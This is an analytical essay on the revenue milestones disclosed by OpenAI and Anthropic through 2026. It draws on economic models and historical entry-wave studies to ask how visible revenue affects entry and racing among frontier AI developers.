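# How visible revenue affects entry and racing among frontier AI developers

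## What AI companies have revealed about their revenue

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the largest companies whose main business is selling general-purpose AI models. Both sold little or nothing before 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 their combined revenue was about $27 billion a quarter. Does such public success attract new competitors? If so, do developers then build more powerful systems faster and less carefully than they otherwise would?

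A revenue milestone is a sales figure, such as $1 billion a year, that becomes known outside the company. Most of the famous milestones in AI are annual figures projected from a few weeks of sales, and a company can pass several of them while losing money.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Suppose a company sells $10 million of AI services in January and its monthly sales rise by $10 million every month, reaching $120 million in December. Its recorded revenue for the year, the sum of all twelve months, is $780 million. Its run-rate revenue in December, that month's sales multiplied by twelve, is $1.44 billion. Both figures are correct. The run rate better reflects how big the business has become, but it assumes that customers will keep buying at December's pace.

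Now suppose that computing, salaries and other operating costs came to $900 million, leaving the company with an operating loss of $120 million. In December, some customers also paid $200 million in advance for next year's services. That money is not yet revenue, but it is cash, so cash flow from operations is positive, at $80 million. The company also once raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Those shares have since risen in value by $500 million, and the company has to record the increase as a cost, which brings its net loss to $620 million. A reporter could truthfully write that this company brought in cash, that it lost $120 million or that it lost $620 million.

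Run-rate revenue has no standard formula. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Some reports instead use annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI company finances, thinks the recurring and run-rate measures are probably close for most AI companies, with some discrepancies.

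A larger difference is in what each company counts as revenue. Anthropic includes everything customers spend on its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the choice matters a good deal when ranking the two companies.

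### The milestones and where they came from

Some of the figures come from the companies themselves. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the company's run rate for each year from 2023 to 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Anthropic disclosed its run rate when it announced new funding in September 2025, and has done so regularly since. In its February funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported growth of more than tenfold a year for three consecutive years. It gave newer figures with its computing deal in April and its next funding round in May (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI said that spring that it was making $2 billion a month, and Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* concluded from this that Anthropic had overtaken it.

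Other figures leaked, usually from material prepared for investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* repeated one such leak, reported by Reuters, and Mills (2026) published another, about OpenAI, in *Scoop*. Securities filings came last, as Anthropic published its recorded revenue only when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the yearly figures, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds the most recent quarter.

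| Period | Company | Figure | How it became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | $2 billion run rate | Company, January 2026 | Friar |
| 2023 | Anthropic | $41 million recorded | Filing, October 2026 | Rijo |
| 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion run rate | Company, January 2026 | Friar |
| 2024 | Anthropic | $386 million recorded | Filing, October 2026 | Rijo |
| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | About $1 billion run rate | Company, September 2025 | Anthropic |
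| August 2025 | Anthropic | Over $5 billion run rate | Company, September 2025 | Anthropic |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion run rate | Company, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6 billion recorded | Filing, October 2026 | Rijo |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion run rate | Company, January 2026 | Friar |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $14 billion run rate | Company | Anthropic |
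| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year | Company | Neowin |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Over $30 billion run rate | Company | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion run rate | Company | Anthropic |
| April to June 2026 | OpenAI | $6.7 billion recorded | Leak | Dina |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion recorded | Filing, October 2026 | Rijo |
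| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion run rate | Leak | The Next Web |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | "Nearing" $70 billion recurring revenue | Leak | Mills |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion run rate | Leak, November 2026 | Dina |
| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | $10 billion recorded | Leak, November 2026 | Dina |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | $17 billion recorded | Filing, November 2026 | Nolan |
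| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion run rate | Leak, December 2026 | Landymore |

Any claim about cause depends on when the revenue figures were published. Anthropic's recorded sales for 2023 to 2025 first appeared in a public filing in October 2026. Until then, the public and founders without inside information had only run rates and press reports, though these were already plentiful in 2025. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion that August and found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate had grown about tenfold since early 2024.

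Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about twice its recorded revenue for the year, as expected when revenue is growing fast. Some people, including the writer Ed Zitron, still doubted the numbers in the spring of 2026. Willison (2026) replied that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that a later filing would expose it. The filing supported Willison's view, since Anthropic's recorded second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it had announced in the middle of that quarter.

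Leaked figures vary more in accuracy. Anthropic showed investors third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and later filed a figure of $16.96 billion, so that leak was nearly right. But the two leaked figures for OpenAI's annual run rate in September were $50 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI's recorded revenue for the quarter equals $40 billion a year, which fits the lower figure much better. A founder or investor who saw only the higher figure would have overestimated the market.

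Growth has also become less regular. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% in the third. OpenAI's rose by almost half in the third quarter, but its run rate was flat in October and November. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that it ended up 20% below what the company had hoped for because customers had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to a poorly received model.

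Sales are also concentrated. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* cites a count of 34 AI startups with nearly $80 billion in combined annualized revenue, about half of it Anthropic's. The total shows that customers will pay for AI, but it is much less useful for estimating what a new entrant could earn.

### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus, called a Form S-1, through the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on June 1. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and an amended version with third-quarter results on November 2. The company listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

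In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. It had an operating loss of roughly $1.7 billion in the first quarter but an operating profit of $974 million in the second, its first in the six quarters that the prospectus covered. Computing costs had fallen sharply relative to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

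Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. Revenue reached $17 billion, but operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. The company attributed this mainly to computing power bought on short contracts, which costs it significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weaker evidence of trouble than it first appears.

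Anthropic prefers an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the cost of paying staff in shares. That margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. But share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders, and it came to $2.2 billion in the first half.

The net losses are much larger, but they are a poorer measure of business performance because they come mostly from revaluing financial instruments. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half, including $72.4 billion from convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors had raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. This made the shares it would owe to noteholders more valuable, and Anthropic had to book the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. According to Parekh, another $8.8 billion came from revaluing other note agreements.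 Without these two items, Anthropic would have been close to break-even for the half-year. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion also came mostly from this kind of charge.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic is profitable. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) called profit "still elusive", citing a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says flatly that the company is profitable, because cash flow was positive and the notes had in effect already become shares. Mowshowitz is right that the net loss is a poor guide to the business, but he wrote a few days before the third-quarter results came out. With those results included, Anthropic has had an operating profit in one of the seven quarters it has disclosed.

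It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's profits can last, and its prospectus includes reasons for doubt. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of sales in the first nine months of the year. The cloud companies that resell Claude also compete with it, and Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, quotes the company's warning to investors that "our losses will continue".

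OpenAI is much further from profit. It has published no comparable filing, but documents seen by the Wall Street Journal put its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. Landymore gives $13.5 billion, probably because that figure includes costs that the adjusted one leaves out. OpenAI's loss grew in dollars but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The two companies have shown beyond reasonable doubt that demand for frontier models is very large, but not yet that selling them yields a lasting profit.

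### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the few most capable in the world at the time. An established developer is a company that already sells such models when a milestone becomes known. An entrant is a new company, or an existing one from another line of business, that starts developing general AI models. Entrants include the young, researcher-led companies with large funding and little or no revenue that the press and investors call "neolabs".

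Counts of frontier developers vary because people define the term differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear on nearly every list, while xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers appear on some. Epoch AI says it has no formal criteria but prioritizes companies with models near the frontier or with large sales, and it has left out Alibaba because it lacked data. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, uses a shorter list, which it calls the "Frontier Five", and rates Anthropic the best business on it.

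Ranking by benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, is less objective than it sounds because the order depends on the test and changes with each release. In February 2026, Anthropic called its week-old Opus 4.6 model the world's leader, but the claim referred to one test of knowledge work. Training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model, is a steadier measure. However, developers often keep that number secret, and a company with efficient methods can make a strong model with less compute.

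Laws on frontier AI need a fixed threshold, and most use training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California also uses revenue, applying its strictest requirements to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's recorded revenue for 2024 would have put it below that threshold. An independent entrant with billions in funding but no revenue would also be below it, however large a model it trains.

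## How a rival's revenue changes the decision to enter

A company that raises billions of dollars before it has anything to sell is betting that the market for AI is large and that it can win part of that market. A rival's revenue is evidence about both. High sales suggest that many customers will pay, but they may also suggest that the company already serving those customers will be hard to beat. Economists developed most of the theory on this with other industries in mind, and it gives reasons to expect revenue to attract competitors and reasons to expect it to deter them.

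### The entry rule

An entrant has to spend heavily on researchers and computing before it knows whether its models will sell. Much of this is a sunk cost, meaning money it cannot recover if it leaves the market. Entering makes sense if

chance that the market is large × chance of winning × prize > sunk cost.

The prize is the present value of the profits that a winner would earn. The rule assumes that a small market is worth nothing to an entrant and that investors care only about the average result. Venture capital funds fit the second assumption fairly well because they expect a few big successes to pay for many failures.

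Suppose the sunk cost is $5 billion and the prize is $40 billion. If the market is large, there is a 0.6 chance that one of the entrants wins the prize and a 0.4 chance that the established developers keep it. Entrants are equally good, so a single entrant has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each of three has a 0.2 chance. At first, everyone puts the chance of a large market at 0.2. A single entrant can then expect 0.2 × 0.6 × $40 billion, or $4.8 billion, which is less than the sunk cost, so nobody enters.

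Now suppose news gets out that an established developer's sales have passed $1 billion a year, a milestone that had a probability of 0.9 if the market is large and 0.1 if it is small. Before the news, the chance of a large market and the milestone was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a small market and the milestone was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given the milestone, the chance that the market is large is therefore 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The entrants' combined expected winnings rise to $16.6 billion. Dividing by the $5 billion cost of entry gives 3.3, so three companies can enter and still expect to gain. With a fourth, each could expect to win only $4.2 billion, which is less than the cost of entry.

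But perhaps sales are high because this developer is unusually good. If outsiders conclude that the entrants' joint chance of winning is 0.2 rather than 0.6, entry is worthwhile for only one of them. At 0.15 it is worthwhile for none, even though everyone now thinks the market is probably large.

| Situation | Chance of a large market | Entrants' joint chance of winning | Combined expected winnings | Entrants |
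|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the milestone | 0.20 | 0.60 | $4.8 billion | 0 |
| After it, with no change in the chance of winning | 0.69 | 0.60 | $16.6 billion | 3 |
| After it, if the leader looks strong | 0.69 | 0.20 | $5.5 billion | 1 |
| After it, if the leader looks very strong | 0.69 | 0.15 | $4.2 billion | 0 |
| After a second milestone, with no change in the chance of winning | 0.95 | 0.60 | $22.9 billion | 4 |

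In the last row, a second piece of news arrives, independent of the first and equally informative. It makes room for one more entrant, but further good news would matter little after that, because even complete certainty would not make room for a fifth. Meanwhile, the leader may look stronger with each milestone it passes. So in this example, early figures do the most to attract entrants, and later ones are more likely to deter them.

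An outsider can misjudge the prize from revenue, because the prize depends on profit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet shown a lasting profit. If the prize were $15 billion instead of $40 billion, the milestone would make room for one entrant instead of three. News of the milestone can also raise the cost of entry by increasing competition for researchers and computing power. If that cost rises from $5 billion to $8 billion, only two can enter.

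### Learning how large the market is

The example allows only two market sizes, so beliefs about demand soon reach an upper limit. In AI, nobody knows how large the market could become. *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) studies such a market, where companies learn the size of demand only when they run out of customers.

In the model, an unknown number of customers each want one unit of a product a year, at a known price. Companies build capacity that has no other use. While capacity is below demand, everything sells at the full price, and everyone learns only that the market is at least as large as what the industry already serves. When capacity first exceeds demand, the price collapses and everyone learns the market's true size.

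Until then, companies keep adding capacity each year up to the point where

cost of one more unit = value of a working unit next year × chance that demand has not run out by then,

with next year's value discounted to today's money. The cost of a unit rises when the whole industry is building quickly. The chance that demand has not run out depends on what people believed about the market's size at the start, which statisticians call the prior.

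Barbarino and Jovanovic use a Pareto prior, in which small markets are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. The chance that a market is larger than some size falls with a power of that size. If the exponent is 2, the chance that demand is more than double what the industry already serves is always one in four, and the expected size of the market is always twice what the industry serves. When the industry serves $10 billion of yearly demand, the expected market is $20 billion. When it serves $100 billion, the expected market is $200 billion, so the expected room for growth has risen from $10 billion to $100 billion. Another $10 billion of capacity also becomes a safer bet, because the chance that demand will cover it rises from 25% to 83%.

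This makes optimism rational as long as demand holds up. Barbarino and Jovanovic prove that investment and share prices rise every year until the crash, although earnings per unit of capacity stay flat. Someone who forecast earnings from past earnings would think investors were irrational.

Barbarino and Jovanovic estimated an exponent of 0.57 when they fitted the model to American telecom companies, whose shares crashed in 2000. The exponent of 2 is simply easier for arithmetic. With an exponent as low as 0.57, very large markets are so likely that the average market size is infinite, so the median is a better guide. The median is 3.4 times what the industry serves, compared with 1.4 times for an exponent of 2.

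Other priors give very different results. *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market under Uncertainty* (Rob, 1988) works through a case in which every market size up to a known maximum is equally likely. Suppose a unit of capacity costs twice what it earns in a year, and money a year from now is worth 90% of money today. The first wave of entrants then fills 29% of the largest possible market, the second 20% and the third 15%. Good news still brings in entrants, but fewer each time, because each successful wave leaves less room below the maximum. With an exponential prior, the expected remaining room stays the same however much the industry sells, so each wave is as large as the last.

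Whether higher revenue should make people more optimistic about the revenue still to come depends on what they already believed about the size of the market. At their latest quarterly pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $108 billion a year. An investor whose prior for the market's size was a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 would now expect a market of $216 billion a year, or $108 billion more than current sales. An investor who thought every size up to $150 billion was equally likely would expect $129 billion, or $21 billion more.

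The Pareto prior seems reasonable for AI, but the evidence behind it is thin. Barbarino and Jovanovic acknowledged in 2004 that they had no data on the sizes of markets, and chose the distribution partly because it fits the sizes of cities and companies. The published version, *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2007), argues that such beliefs are appropriate if most new markets are duds and only a few become large. A less extreme assumption can also produce a boom. *Increasing optimism and demand uncertainty*, which extends Rob's model, uses a mixture of exponential priors and finds that a boom always comes before the crash. That mixture would suit an investor who thinks AI is either an ordinary software market or something far bigger, and who finds the ordinary version less plausible with every extra billion in sales.

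The model has a more serious limitation for the question of entry, which is that it describes an industry's capacity and not the number of companies in it. Its results are the same whether newcomers or existing companies build that capacity. It gives a good reason why investment in AI should rise with revenue, but all of that investment could still be in data centers for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A boom of this kind can end without any fall in sales. *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) gives a simple model in which a company's dividends grow until an unknown date and then stay level. Suppose investors think growth could stop at any time in the next ten years, with every date equally likely. At first they expect it to last five years. After seven years of growth, they expect it to last eight and a half in total, and they have paid for their shares accordingly. If growth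 stops then, the share price drops, although dividends are at their highest ever. An entrant that needs new funding every year would be exposed if a rival's growth disappointed investors in this way. OpenAI's recent stall could be an early case. But growth in these models stops for good and everyone knows it, while two flat months at one company could have many causes.

### Waiting for others to go first

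If companies can learn from earlier entrants, each has a reason to let others go first. In Rob's model, a company that waits gives up early profits but avoids building for customers who may not exist. Rob was thinking of companies that read rivals' financial statements, employment figures and business news before deciding whether to enter. He expected those rivals to try to hide this information and only partly succeed.

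Rob also found that companies enter more slowly than would be best for society as a whole. An early entrant that discovers demand has run out saves later companies from a wasteful investment, but nobody pays it for that information, so too few companies enter early. In the published version, *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob 1991), entry also slows over time under certain restrictions. Barbarino and Jovanovic reached a similar conclusion about telecoms. They argue that, given what people knew in the 1990s, the industry should have built faster and crashed sooner. This argument includes only the costs and benefits that pass through the market, and it would need revising for a product that could harm people who neither buy nor sell it.

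In other models, investors have private information. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, suppose that each potential investor knows something relevant and reveals it by investing, so everyone has a reason to watch the others. In an earlier version with the same title, Gale and Chamley (1992) found that beyond some point, additional players only increase the number who wait. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse.

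*Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) describes how such a quiet period might end. People carry on as usual and keep what they know to themselves until the private evidence is strong enough for a few of them to change course. Others see this and react. Something similar could happen in AI if cloud providers, large customers and investors each knew about part of a company's sales before it published the total. Entry would then look sudden, even though the knowledge behind it had built up slowly.

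A company that waits also risks losing the best position to a rival. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) compares the larger market share the first investor gains with the information the second gains. The two companies race to invest first if the market share advantage is worth more, and each waits for the other to invest if the information is worth more.

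*Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models two companies that privately look for signs that a market is bad. Early on, neither has looked for long, so entering reveals little, and each mainly wants to enter before its rival. Later, entering reveals that a company has searched for a long time without finding anything wrong. The rival would follow at once, so each would prefer the other to enter first. The result can be some early entry, then a pause, then more entry.

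The companies in this model can see a rival enter but cannot see what it earns. When revenue is public, a follower no longer has to guess from a rival's behavior whether the market is good, so it gains less by waiting longer. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to think that a revenue milestone affects when companies enter, even if they would have entered eventually.

Competition can also lead companies to enter a market before there is any revenue to see, as *Strategic Entry Before Demand Takes Off* (Shen and Villas-Boas, 2010) shows with a two-period model. Suppose that a market will be worth $10 billion to a single company, but only $2 billion each to two. Entry costs $6 billion, customers will arrive next year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. A company with no potential rivals would wait until next year to enter. With two potential entrants, each has a 42%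 chance of entering this year, because entering first would keep the other out. If neither does, each has a 50% chance of entering next year.

It is difficult to test whether a rival's revenue leads other companies to enter. Companies that entered before a revenue milestone may have been responding to the same prospects that later produced the revenue, and some of those that entered afterwards would have done so anyway.

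### Too many entrants on one signal

In the worked example, the milestone makes room for three entrants, but the entry rule doesn't determine which three. Suppose ten teams of researchers read the same news, and each has to commit before it knows what the others will do. If they all reason in the same way, each will enter with a probability of about 33%, which makes entering and staying out equally attractive. On average, 3.3 teams enter. But about 42% of the time four or more do, and each of them can then expect to lose money, even though none misjudged the market or the odds.

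Bertomeu (2009) argues in *Endogenous shakeouts* that this kind of uncertainty can explain why many new industries see a burst of entry, followed by the rapid exit of most early entrants. Excess entry can be large, particularly in highly competitive industries and where investment costs are low. The high cost of developing frontier AI should limit it. Publicity around large funding rounds should also help, since a team that hears of three well-funded rivals can still decide not to enter.

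One danger of publicity is herding, in which people set aside what they know and copy others' choices because they think those choices reflect good information. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) explores whether herding could cause swings in the whole economy. In its model, investors are rational, but information about a new technology of unknown quality is scattered among them.

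When everyone sees the same revenue figure, others' choices become harder to interpret. Suppose a revenue milestone leads an investor to raise her estimate of the probability that the market is large from 0.2 to 0.69, and she then sees another fund back an AI company. If she treats that investment as independent evidence as strong as the milestone, her estimate rises to 0.95. But if the other fund was only reacting to the same milestone, she has counted one fact twice. Similarly, ten AI companies founded after one announcement may be little more evidence of a large market than the announcement alone.

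Founders may also overrate themselves. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested this in a laboratory game. In each round, a group of people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market that they knew had two, four, six or eight places. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Those who stayed out neither won nor lost money. With four places and nine entrants, the five losers together lose the same $50 that the winners gain, so a tenth entrant would put the group at a loss overall.

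Camerer and Lovallo ranked the entrants by chance in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or trivia questions in others. People entered more often when skill decided the ranking. The difference was greater among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect. A researcher who founds a neolab might make the same mistake, feeling sure of success because they are better than almost everyone in the field and forgetting that the other founders are too.

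Grieco and Hogarth suggest instead that people like to take uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent. They report an experiment that supports this, in which overconfidence as such plays no role. The cause matters more for policy than for predicting how many will enter, since better information about the odds might correct overconfidence but would do less to deter people who enjoy the bet.

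Later experiments give more reason to doubt that the result applies to AI. People tended to enter contests on easy tasks too often and contests on hard tasks too rarely, apparently because they noticed that a task was hard for them but overlooked that it was hard for everyone else. Training a frontier model is among the hardest commercial tasks, so the same bias could discourage entry. Risking a $10 loss in a laboratory is also very different from making a decision that several investors must approve, although those investors may be overconfident about their own judgment.

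### When revenue attracts and when it deters

In the worked example, the same revenue could bring in three entrants or none, depending on what it revealed about the leader. *Bayesian Signaling and Entry Decisions under Uncertain Market Conditions* (Issah and Pramanik, 2026) models this problem. An established company is either strong or weak, and only the company knows which. An entrant pays a sunk cost, then earns money if the company is weak and nothing if it is strong. The entrant observes the size of the market, measured in revenue, and waits until demand is high enough to justify the risk that the company is strong.

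A weak company can put off that moment by imitating a strong one, for example by keeping prices low or spending heavily on advertising. This idea builds on an older theory by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, in which a company charges less than it could to persuade rivals that its costs are low. In Issah and Pramanik's model, the imitation stops when demand is weak, because few rivals would want to enter anyway. Their data come from two American energy companies, Enterprise Products Partners and Targa Resources, whose revenue from 2010 to 2024 broadly followed the patterns the model predicts. The data illustrate the model more than they test it, because they don't show entrants staying away in response to a signal.

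If this theory is right, an outsider should care about prices and costs as well as sales. Ten billion dollars in sales at low prices and healthy margins suggests a strong company, while the same sales at high prices and little profit suggest that a more efficient rival could do well. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from run-rate figures, but can from a prospectus. A potential entrant could take the steep fall in Anthropic's computing costs relative to its revenue as a sign that AI is becoming more profitable or that Anthropic is becoming harder to compete with.

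A developer may earn a lot because its market is closed to newcomers, so high prices don't prove that another company could enter profitably. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes an established developer that sells a model to a business customer over two periods, with a possible entrant in the second. If the entrant could not recover its costs even by winning the customer, the established developer can charge a monopoly price without attracting entry. An entrant that came in because of the high revenue would lose money. If winning the customer would be profitable for the entrant, the established developer has to commit to a low price to keep it out.

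Under the entry rule, if the prize and the cost stay the same, a milestone makes entry more attractive when it raises the chance of a large market by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of winning. In the worked example, the chance of a large market rises about 3.5-fold, so entry would become less attractive only if the entrants' joint chance of winning fell from 0.6 to below about 0.17.

A rival's revenue is more likely to attract entrants when the figure is a surprise. Investors who thought a large AI market had a 20% chance of emerging learn a lot from $1 billion in sales, while those who already put the chance at 90% mostly learn who is ahead. Revenue is also more likely to attract entrants if people think the market could grow to many times its current size and if margins are high enough for a new entrant to make a substantial profit. Rising wages and computing costs make entry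 less attractive.

The evidence on the chance of winning is mixed. Anthropic overtook OpenAI after starting far behind in revenue, so OpenAI's large lead was not decisive. But Anthropic was already selling models in 2023, so its success is better evidence that an established developer can catch up than that a newcomer can.

The theories also differ on when companies will enter and where they will compete. If revenue attracts companies mainly by changing their beliefs about the size of the market, the surprising early revenue figures of 2023 to 2025 should have brought in more new developers, relative to their size, than the much larger figures of 2026. If revenue mainly shows how strong the leaders are, new companies should avoid competing with them directly and choose products or methods the leaders have neglected.

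## Entry waves in earlier industries

Economists have counted the producers of dozens of new products, from zippers to rocket engines. In most of these markets, the number of producers rose quickly at some point, in an entry wave, and later fell in a shakeout, usually while output kept growing. The reasons firms entered are harder to determine. They may have entered because they saw others succeed, but a new technology, an expired patent or readily available funding could have caused the same rise.

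### How the number of producers rises and falls

In a 1982 study, the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper traced 46 products and divided a typical product's history into five stages. At first, only the original producers make the product. Many companies then enter, until entry slows to roughly the rate of exit. Later the number of producers falls, and then it stays steady until something new disturbs the market.

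Jovanovic and Tse (2006) note in *Creative Destruction in Industries* that in Gort and Klepper's data, rapid entry rarely comes straight after a product's launch. Cars sold poorly for years, and few companies made them early on. This fits the idea that companies wait for proof that customers will buy, but it could also be because early cars were too expensive or unreliable to be a good business. Televisions and penicillin were exceptions, and many companies entered those markets as soon as they got going after the Second World War.

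Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, checked the pattern on 33 products with data up to 1991, counting producers in a trade directory of American manufacturers. For 25 of them, the number of producers rose and fell as expected. The time from launch to peak ranged from five years for electric shavers to 53 years for gyroscopes and outboard motors. Seven products, including ball-point pens, contact lenses and video cassette recorders, had not peaked by the end of the data, so a shakeout is common but not certain. All but two of the 33 products came from Gort and Klepper's original pool, so the study is better evidence that their counts were sound than that the pattern holds in other industries.

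According to Agarwal, Gort and Klepper thought the pattern arose because companies enter while people outside the existing producers hold much of the knowledge about a new product, and stop entering when those producers' own experience matters more. If they were right, an entry wave begins because outsiders know how to make the product, whether or not they have seen anyone else's sales.

### Measuring the demonstration effect

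Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, tried to measure the demonstration effect, the rise in entry that comes from seeing others succeed in a market. They reasoned that entering looks less risky when more companies have already done it. Suppose that N companies could make a product and n of them already do. In the simplest version of the model,

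net entry in a year = a × n × (N − n) − b × n,

where a × n is the chance that any one outsider enters that year, and b is the share of existing producers that leave.

In an example with 100 possible producers, a is 0.005 and b is 0.1, so each existing producer adds 0.5 percentage points to an outsider's yearly chance of entering, and 10% of producers leave each year. With two producers, each outsider has a 1% chance of entering, so about one company enters a year. With 40 producers, the chance is 20%, so 12 companies enter and four leave. With 80, eight enter and eight leave, and growth stops. The number of producers follows a logistic curve, an S shape that rises slowly, steepens and then levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches had used the same model for the spread of hybrid corn among farmers. Without a demonstration effect, each outsider's chance of entering would stay the same every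 year, and the most companies would enter in the first year, when there were the most outsiders.

Gort and Konakayama then added the industry's accumulated experience, measured by its total past output. They used growth in output per producer as a sign that demand was growing faster than supply, which should raise prices and make entry more profitable. They also included patents and product improvements as signs of technical change, and allowed for companies leaving when output or prices fell short of expectations.

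Only six of the 46 products had complete enough records: DDT, streptomycin, styrene, television receivers, transistors and cathode ray tubes. Each had eight to 12 years of data, all from between 1944 and 1965. On average, a 1% increase in the number of existing producers was associated with 1.87% more entry, and a 1% increase in accumulated experience with 2.88% less. Neither growth in output per producer nor the measures of technical change had a significant effect on entry. Disappointing output and prices led producers to leave, but only after a delay.

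These results fit the theory that success in a market both attracts and deters entrants, here because each sale gives the seller more experience and a better reputation. The net effect on entry also depends on how fast experience and the number of producers grow, so the larger figure for experience does not show that deterrence is stronger.

A count of producers is an imperfect measure of visible success. A company close to bankruptcy adds as much to the count as the market leader, and the count stays the same if one producer's sales rise tenfold. The count can also predict entry even when new companies aren't responding to the success of existing ones. If a cheaper component attracts new companies for several years in a row, a high count one year will be followed by more entry the next. And the more producers there are, the more engineers know how to make the product and can leave to start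 their own companies.

The choice of years is another weakness. Each product's data end when the number of producers peaks, so entry has to fade as accumulated output nears its final total. Experience could therefore seem to deter entry simply because it rises with time. Gort and Konakayama checked for this by adding the number of years left until the peak, and found that it explained nothing more. This eases the concern, but the sample is still small, with 58 yearly observations on six products.

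Growth in output per producer is the study's closest measure to a revenue milestone, so its lack of effect is weak evidence against the idea that growing sales attract competitors. Output can grow while revenue falls, and prices were dropping fast in several of these markets. Outsiders may not have known the figures, and a rough measure could easily miss a real effect in such a small sample. The study gives much stronger support to the claim that entrants attract more entrants than to the claim that one company's revenue attracts them.

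### Why shakeouts come early or late

An entry wave matters less for AI if most of the entrants soon disappear. Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts come sooner in industries where prices fall faster, which they treat as a sign of rapid technical progress. In their model, machines keep improving and the price of the product keeps falling, so an old machine earns less every year. Its owner scraps it once its earnings no longer cover its upkeep. Some owners then leave the industry instead of buying a new machine. Many of them bought their first machines when the industry began, so they leave at around the same time.

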